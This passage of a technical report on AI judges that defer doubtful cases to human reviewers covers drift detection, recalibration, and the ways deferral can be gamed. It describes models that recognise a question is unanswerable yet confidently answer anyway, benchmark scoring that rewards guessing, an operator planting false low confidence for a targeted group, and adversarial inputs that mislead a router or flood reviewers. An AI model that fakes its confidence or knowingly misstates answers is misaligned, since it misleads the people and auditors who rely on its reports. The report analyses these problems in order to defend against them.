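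Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the judge now scores every anchor 0.2 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. The rescaled gap falls by 0.1, so the wealth grows by a factor of 1.1 with each anchor and passes 100 after 49 anchors. Real scores vary more, so detection usually takes longer.

Let $\tau_{\text{main}}$ and $\tau_{\text{anchor}}$ be the points at which the two alarms go off, or infinity if they never do. If at least one goes off, the monitor assigns the cause as follows:

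$$\text{judge if } \tau_{\text{anchor}}\le\tau_{\text{main}}+W,\qquad \text{product if } \tau_{\text{anchor}}>\tau_{\text{main}}+W.$$

The waiting period $W$ is there because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main alarm may go off first. Without it, the operator might withdraw a product that had nothing wrong with it.

Li tested the monitor on two real changes of judge. Li used 200 anchors, scored one anchor for every five outputs, and set a waiting period of 300 outputs for the stricter prompt. The delay is the median number of outputs between the change and the anchor alarm.

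| Change | Outputs | Correctly blamed on the judge | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | chatbot answers | 60 of 60 runs | 498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | summaries | 50 of 60 | 555 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | chatbot answers | 57 of 60 | 370 |
| Stricter scoring prompt | summaries | 60 of 60 | 205 |

The monitor detected a larger simulated change after 120 to 140 outputs. Detecting the change of Gemini version took roughly 100 anchor scores. The prompt results are the better test of attribution, because the new Gemini version was more lenient and the main alarm responds only to falling scores. With 50 anchors and one scored for every 20 outputs, the monitor caught the version change in only 4 of 60 runs on either kind of output.

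The system was less reliable at finding real declines in the product. It missed 17 of 60 declines in chatbot answers and 2 of 60 in summaries, and wrongly attributed another two in each case to the judge. The full system cost about 64% as much as scoring every output with the strong judge. A version that cost 21% as much missed most declines. For comparison, a standard statistical test repeated after every anchor gave false alarms in 75% of chatbot runs where nothing had changed.

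The support company could record whether each anchor falls below the escalation threshold as 1 or 0, then apply the same betting test to those values. If the live escalation rate rises and the anchors' rate doesn't, the cause is probably a change in the replies. The anchors need new labels whenever the policy changes. The test also pools the anchors, so a judge that changed only on refund promises would be harder to catch.

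### Weekly checks at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring in a live service. Netflix used a model to write short explanations of why it recommended a title, and a judge to check them. The system returned each failed explanation to the writing model with the judge's reason, and dropped it if it still failed after three retries.

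Every week, people rated about 300 explanations, some that passed at once, some that passed after revision, and some that the system dropped. This shows both what the judge wrongly accepts and what it wrongly rejects. At least three people rated each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. For each measure of agreement $M$, the judge had to satisfy

$$M(\text{judge})\ \ge\ \text{mean of } M(\text{raters})-2\,\text{sd of } M(\text{raters}).$$

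Suppose three raters score 90%, 93% and 96%. Their mean is 93% and their standard deviation is 3 points, so the judge needs at least 87%. In a harder week, the raters might score 78%, 86% and 94%, and the judge would need only 70%. The wider band avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find difficult. But careless rating also widens the band, which could hide a decline in the judge's performance. With only three raters, the standard deviation is also a very rough estimate.

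Kong and colleagues sampled more heavily from newly added titles and checked the judge against the band separately on those titles, because a judge may do well on familiar titles and badly on new ones. If the judge falls below the band, the system automatically revises the judge's instructions, a person has to approve the revision, and the old version stays available for rollback. The judge stayed within the band throughout a five-week trial, so the trial never tested revision and rollback on live traffic.

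The raters also noticed problems that the agreement figures did not show, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultures. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that both the raters and the judge use, so the two standards change together.

The researchers treat a lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass as a sign that the writing model has got worse. But Guo's results suggest that a stricter judge can also cause a large fall. The human ratings would help to tell these causes apart.

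### Recalibrate, hold the rate or hold the error limit?

Once the company knows the cause, it has to decide what to keep constant.

| Response | What stays constant | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold | the confidence needed to accept a verdict | workload and error rate |
| Hold the escalation rate | reviewers' workload | error rate among accepted verdicts |
| Hold the error limit | the highest tolerated error rate | workload, up to a review of every case |

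If only the case mix has changed and confidence is still well calibrated, the company can keep a threshold based on costs. Chow's rule applies to each case separately, so the share of refund promises doesn't matter unless a longer queue has made reviews more expensive. Holding the escalation rate constant would make the judge decide some of the extra doubtful cases. That may be unavoidable when reviewers have no time left, but it makes the audits more important.

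Holding the error limit protects customers but can require many more reviewers. Priye and colleagues required at least 90% of accepted predictions to be right. When requests that fitted none of the system's categories rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of the predictions accepted under the old threshold were right. Correcting for the known change in mix raised this to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. When 5% of confident correct predictions became errors, recalibrating on new labels met the limit at 51.7% coverage. At that coverage, the support company would have to review about 4,800 replies a day. When 10% became errors, no threshold passed the test, so the system accepted nothing.

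Recalibrating also takes more labels when the true error rate is closer to the limit. Priye and colleagues calculate how many are needed to show, with an exact test, that each of 50 groups has an error rate below 10%. To have an 80% chance of passing, each group needs 450 labelled accepted cases if its true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%.

If a new judge version has moved all the scores, recalibration can correct the average without correcting every case. The change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would make an unchanged group of Sunkavalli's students appear 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human marks removed this false decline on average. But with the strictest of the cheap judges, the same kind of correction still left 26% of all essays on the wrong side of a pass mark of 600. Zhang and Yang found that the new version of Gemma was stricter on weak proposals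 and more lenient on strong ones, so the correction can't be the same for every case.

Recalibrating on a fixed schedule can itself add instability. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) followed a prediction model over nine years. Regular recalibration lowered calibration error on average but made it vary more between periods. Acting only when a monitor detected drift cost about 73% less than retraining the model every period and kept most of the benefit.

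If a judge update is bad, going back to the previous version is simpler than recalibrating, but only possible while the vendor still offers that version. One of Sunkavalli's 12 judges became unavailable partway through the study. Before the vendor's cut-off, the company should run the new version alongside the old one on stored and live replies, and choose the new threshold before switching.

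## How can deferral be gamed or degraded?

The methods so far assume that everyone wants the judge to escalate the right cases, but some people gain when it doesn't. A developer may want a better benchmark score, an operator may want to keep certain customers waiting, a support worker may want a forbidden refund promise to go out, and an outsider may want to overload the reviewers. Depending on their goal, they may gain from too little escalation, which lets wrong verdicts through, or too much, which causes delays and uses up reviewers' time.

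### How benchmark scores reward developers

Developers compete on benchmark scores, and the confidence threshold that gives the best score depends on how the benchmark counts abstentions. The table shows three scoring methods applied to the earlier sample of 1,000 labelled replies. The judge abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold.

| Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among verdicts given | Right among all replies | Average score, with a penalty of 4 per error |
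|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 920 | 80 | 0 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 776 | 24 | 200 | 97.0% | 77.6% | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 396 | 4 | 600 | 99.0% | 39.6% | 0.38 |

Every row uses the same underlying judge. The version that skips 60% of the replies ranks first when the score drops abstentions from the denominator, and the version that never abstains ranks first when abstentions count as errors. The threshold of 0.80, which had the lowest total cost in the earlier calculation, ranks first only under the score with a penalty.

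Let $p$ be the chance that the judge's best verdict is right. If a right verdict earns 1 point, and a wrong verdict or an abstention earns 0, a guess earns $p$ on average. Guessing is then better than abstaining however small $p$ is. If each error instead costs $L$ points, guessing is better only when

$$p-L(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{L}{1+L}.$$

For the kettle reply, where $p$ is 0.62, a guess scores an average of 0.62 points with no penalty, 0.24 with a penalty of 1 and −0.90 with a penalty of 4. A penalty of 1 never makes abstaining the better choice for a judge with two labels, because its best label always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A penalty of 4 is equivalent to the earlier costs of 5 for an error and 1 for a review, and puts the cut-off at 0.80.

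*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing, which helps explain why language models state falsehoods confidently instead of admitting uncertainty. If two models know the same things and only one guesses when unsure, that model will have higher accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, includes a proof that abstaining is never the best response under this scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer.

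Scoring models by plain accuracy can reward guessing over abstaining. Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate this. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the answers right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. By plain accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, but it was right on only 21% of the questions it answered, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so the older model's lead had come from guessing more often.

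Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses models to grade replies to real users, and its instructions could still lead those models to grade "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors.

### Does it help to state the penalty?

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tested how this would affect developers' incentives using a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, this method lowered accuracy for all four models they tried, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for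 each error and the score applied it, the same method raised all four models' average scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

Without the method, all four models still guessed too much at penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on everything. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

A more serious objection is that a model may abstain more often without responding to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. When the prompt gave a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8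 percentage points, when the rate should have risen. The models seem to have responded to the wording, as others did to an added "Unknown" label, and hardly at all to the threshold.

Without the extra line, the higher threshold reduced abstention by 5.5 points. One version made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. Larger models may do better. Moon's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the four models Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose.

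Moon also applied the threshold in code, using a corrected estimate of the chance that each answer was right. This method answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It clearly scored better than the extra line at 0.5, but at 0.75 it was hard to tell which was better. When Moon fitted the correction on trivia questions and used it on questions about less-known subjects, the method scored worse at 0.75 than abstaining on everything. Both results support the earlier advice to apply thresholds in code and fit corrections on the operator's own cases.

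*I-CALM* (2026) studies whether describing payoffs to deployed models can make them abstain, without changing any benchmarks. According to Moon, it found that models respond far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, and mostly to whether there is a reward, not its size. An operator could therefore use such wording to make a judge more cautious in general, but probably not to set a precise threshold.

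### How training changes abstention

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that a new benchmark score affects training directly only if developers also train on that benchmark. It describes a common way of training on school mathematics problems, in which a response earns a reward only if it contains the right number. Declining never earns a reward, so this training favours models that always produce a number.

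This may be why models trained to reason step by step are worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* tests 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including some with false premises or missing details. Reasoning training weakened abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, and larger models were little better than small ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models and also attributes the weakness to reasoning training.

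The models often detect that a question is unsolvable or lacks information, but they may answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that they recognise internally when a question has no solution but don't state this in their output. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, still made up an answer more than 40% of the time when its reasoning explicitly noted a missing fact. A judge that behaved this way might write that the kettle reply lacks an approval record and then return "complies".

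Li and Gu changed this behaviour with ten small updates on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but leaves out the rate for the first minutes. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions. A frozen copy of the model, with an added instruction to abstain if the question was unanswerable, then assigned probabilities to the possible next words at each point in those solutions. Training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's, so it needed no correct answers or labels. The table shows the results on 744 other questions.

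| Version of Qwen3-4B | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Right on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Original, with the added instruction | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |
| Trained on the same problem with the rate included | 45.8% | 0.0% | 90.3% |

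The complete problem in the last row produced no gain, which shows that leaving out the rate matters. The choice of problem also matters, since two other incomplete problems raised abstention on answerable questions to more than 6%, and two more barely changed anything. In a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, the payphone problem raised correct abstention only from 53.5% to 64.1%.

A change this small could greatly increase reviewers' workload. Suppose a support judge had the same rates, and 500 of its 10,000 daily replies were undecidable. Before the update, it would abstain on 235, all undecidable. After the update, it would abstain on about 735, including 304 decidable ones. A vendor that reported only accuracy on decidable cases would disclose a drop of 3.5 percentage points, but not that the customer's review workload had tripled.

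Developers can also reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for answering "I don't know" and found that the size of the reward controlled the trade-off between giving right answers and avoiding wrong ones. Moderate rewards greatly reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The developer's choice of reward therefore partly determines how many cases all customers have to review, even though their costs differ.

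### False uncertainty from the operator

An operator can also abuse abstention deliberately. Suppose a lender wants to avoid a group of applicants but can't openly reject them. It could make its model report low confidence for that group and send their applications to a slow review with extra paperwork. Regulators would see few rejections, and the delays would look like caution.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model's owner can lower the model's confidence for one chosen group in a dataset with almost no change in accuracy. The table gives results from four of the paper's tests, with calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1.

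| Prediction | Targeted group | Share of cases | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | under 35, low credit score, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 |
| High income | married people in professional jobs | 8.4% | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 |
| Age from a photograph | white men | 22.9% | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 |
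| Type of object in a photograph | willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0%, 83.9% | 0.066, 0.182 |

An audit that measured only accuracy would find nothing wrong. On the loan data, the altered model's predictions were still correct for 94% of the targeted applicants. But calibration error at least doubled in every test, because the model was much more accurate on the targeted people than its confidence implied.

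An auditor can look for this gap between confidence and accuracy, but a dishonest operator might make up the confidence scores, and an honest one may not want to hand over its model. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the operator prove a statement without revealing anything else, including how its model works. The operator commits to one model, then proves that this model produced the scores for the auditor's labelled cases and that the gap stays below an agreed limit at every confidence level.

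The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model and 333 seconds for the age-estimation model. Auditing 1,000 cases would take seven minutes for the loan model. For the age model, it would take almost four days and require transferring about 1.27 terabytes of data. Language models are much larger than either, so this kind of proof is probably impractical for most model judges at present.

The audit may miss the gap if the auditor's cases include few people from the targeted group. Models built in good faith are also often badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of bad intent. The proof covers only the model's scores, so an operator with a perfectly calibrated model could still set a stricter threshold for one group or review that group's cases last.

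Other operators gain from escalating too little. If the support company removed its threshold of 0.80, it would save 2,000 reviews a day, or about 133 hours of work at four minutes each. If its reviewers had been correcting every error in the escalated cases, wrong verdicts would rise from 240 to 800 a day. The company's reports would show coverage rising from 80% to 100%, which readers could mistake for an improvement in the judge.

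### Feedback from the people being judged

Support workers whose drafts go through the judge usually gain when it lets doubtful replies pass. Some may learn which writing style raises the judge's confidence. They may also influence the threshold if the company adjusts it based on their feedback. A worker who wants a refund promise to go out has little reason to report that the judge was wrong to clear it.

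*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents a way to set abstention thresholds when the feedback may come from an adversary. In its model, the adversary knows everything the system has done so far and chooses each question and the answer that counts as correct. The system draws a threshold at random from a distribution that it keeps updating, then answers or abstains. If it answers, it sees only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

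The system can also learn about other thresholds from each outcome. If the judge has a confidence of 0.85 and its accepted verdict gets a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.85 would have let the same mistake through. If the judge abstains at that confidence, every threshold above 0.85 would also have made it abstain. With $H$ thresholds to choose from, using this information shrinks the bound on avoidable losses by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, which is ten for 100 thresholds.

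The method can let the error rate exceed the limit, but it ensures that the expected number of errors beyond the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of cases. When the number of cases quadruples, the bound on these excess errors doubles, so the bound per case halves.

The limit protects against too little escalation but not too much, because a system that always abstains also meets it. Lee and colleagues treat a low abstention rate as a secondary goal. An adversary who keeps supplying hard cases could therefore fill the review queue.

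The guarantee also holds only if the feedback is accurate. Suppose 10% of the accepted "complies" verdicts are wrong, and workers report only one in five of those errors. The measured error rate is then 2%. If the company's limit is 5%, the system may lower its threshold even though the true rate is twice the limit. No learning method can correct for errors that nobody reports, so the feedback that sets the threshold should come from people who don't benefit from the verdict.

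### Attacks from outside

In learned deferral, a router decides who handles each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, showed that small changes to the input can mislead the router and ruin the system's results, even though the model and the experts are as accurate as before. They also trained a more robust router, SARD. The table compares SARD with standard routers on three tasks. In the last column, the attack steers cases towards a particular expert.

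| Task and measure | Router | No attack | General attack | Attack favouring one expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling photographs (accuracy) | standard | 72.8% | 17.2% | 13.4% |
| | SARD | 67.0% | 49.8% | 64.8% |
| Estimating house prices (error, lower is better) | standard | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| | SARD | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Finding objects in photographs (precision score) | standard | 44.4 | 9.7 | 17.4 |
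| | SARD | 43.9 | 39.0 | 39.7 |

On the first task, the defence costs 5.8 percentage points of accuracy when nobody is attacking. Whether that is worth paying depends on the share of cases under attack, $s$. If all errors count equally, SARD has higher overall accuracy against the general attack when

$$32.6\,s>5.8\,(1-s),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>0.15.$$

The corresponding share for the attack favouring the weak expert is about 10%. For finding objects it is below 2%, and for house prices the defence causes no loss. These results come from images and housing data, and the experts in the first task were simulated. They don't show how easily someone could mislead a judge that reads text, but they suggest that an operator should test the routing component separately, because testing only the judges wouldn't reveal this weakness.

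Montreuil and colleagues suggest a financial motive for such attacks. If the system pays an expert for each case, an attacker working with that expert can profit by sending the expert more cases. An outside review company that charges by the case has the same incentive if it also sets the support judge's threshold, and it needs no technical attack to act on it.

Other attackers may only want to disrupt the service. Rabanser and colleagues describe work by Lorenz and colleagues from 2023, in which outsiders tampered with training data or inputs so that many cases went to the fallback. This makes the system slower or more expensive without causing the model to give any wrong verdicts.

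Suppose the support reviewers can handle 500 replies a day and the judge normally escalates 500. An outsider then sends messages that lead to another 1,000 escalations. If the reviewers pick cases at random, they will reach only about 167 of the 500 genuine ones that day. The harm is greater if unreviewed cases eventually go through, as suspicious transfers did in the earlier simulation of Brazil's payment system. A reply containing a forbidden promise can then go out unread, just as if the judge had never escalated it.

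### How well do the safeguards work?

No single safeguard covers all of these problems.

| Safeguard | Problems it can reveal or limit | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting coverage with accuracy | a judge that skips hard cases, or guesses on them | false uncertainty about a small group |
| Random audits of accepted verdicts | lowered thresholds, misleading style, false feedback | unnecessary escalation |
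| Calibration checks by group | false uncertainty | stricter thresholds or slower reviews for one group |
| Limits per source | flooding from a few accounts | flooding from many accounts |

Even when developers report coverage, they still choose the threshold. A company comparing judges can make that choice itself by setting each judge's threshold to give the same coverage, or by scoring all the judges with a penalty based on its own costs. If a judge itself determines when to abstain, Moon recommends reporting how often it abstains, which cases it answers, and whether its abstentions change with the stated threshold.

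Random audits catch wrong accepted verdicts whatever the cause. The company should draw the sample after the judge has decided, because workers who knew which drafts the auditors would read could be careful with only those. These audits won't reveal that somebody has lowered the judge's confidence on easy replies, because the accepted verdicts will look as accurate as ever. To detect that, the company has to check how often the judge's hidden verdict was right on the cases it escalated.

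It should do this separately for each group of customers. Suppose the judge escalates 50 Polish replies with an average confidence of 0.65. If that confidence is accurate, about 33 of its verdicts should be right. If 47 are right, chance is an implausible explanation, because a result that high would occur less than once in 100,000 samples. If all customers were checked together, a gap of 30 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of cases would add only about 0.6 points to the average. A company that is deliberately delaying a group won't publish this check, so outside auditors need access to the labelled cases and to escalation rates and waiting times by group.

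Limiting escalations per source is simple and works well against a single account. In the flooding example, a limit of 20 escalations per customer per day would reduce the extra 1,000 to 20, and reviewers would reach about 481 of the 500 genuine cases. If the same 1,000 came from 50 accounts, the limit would make no difference. If the judge's own verdict decides cases above the limit, anyone who has used up their limit can get doubtful replies through without review. Holding those cases is safer, though it will sometimes delay an honest customer with many orders.
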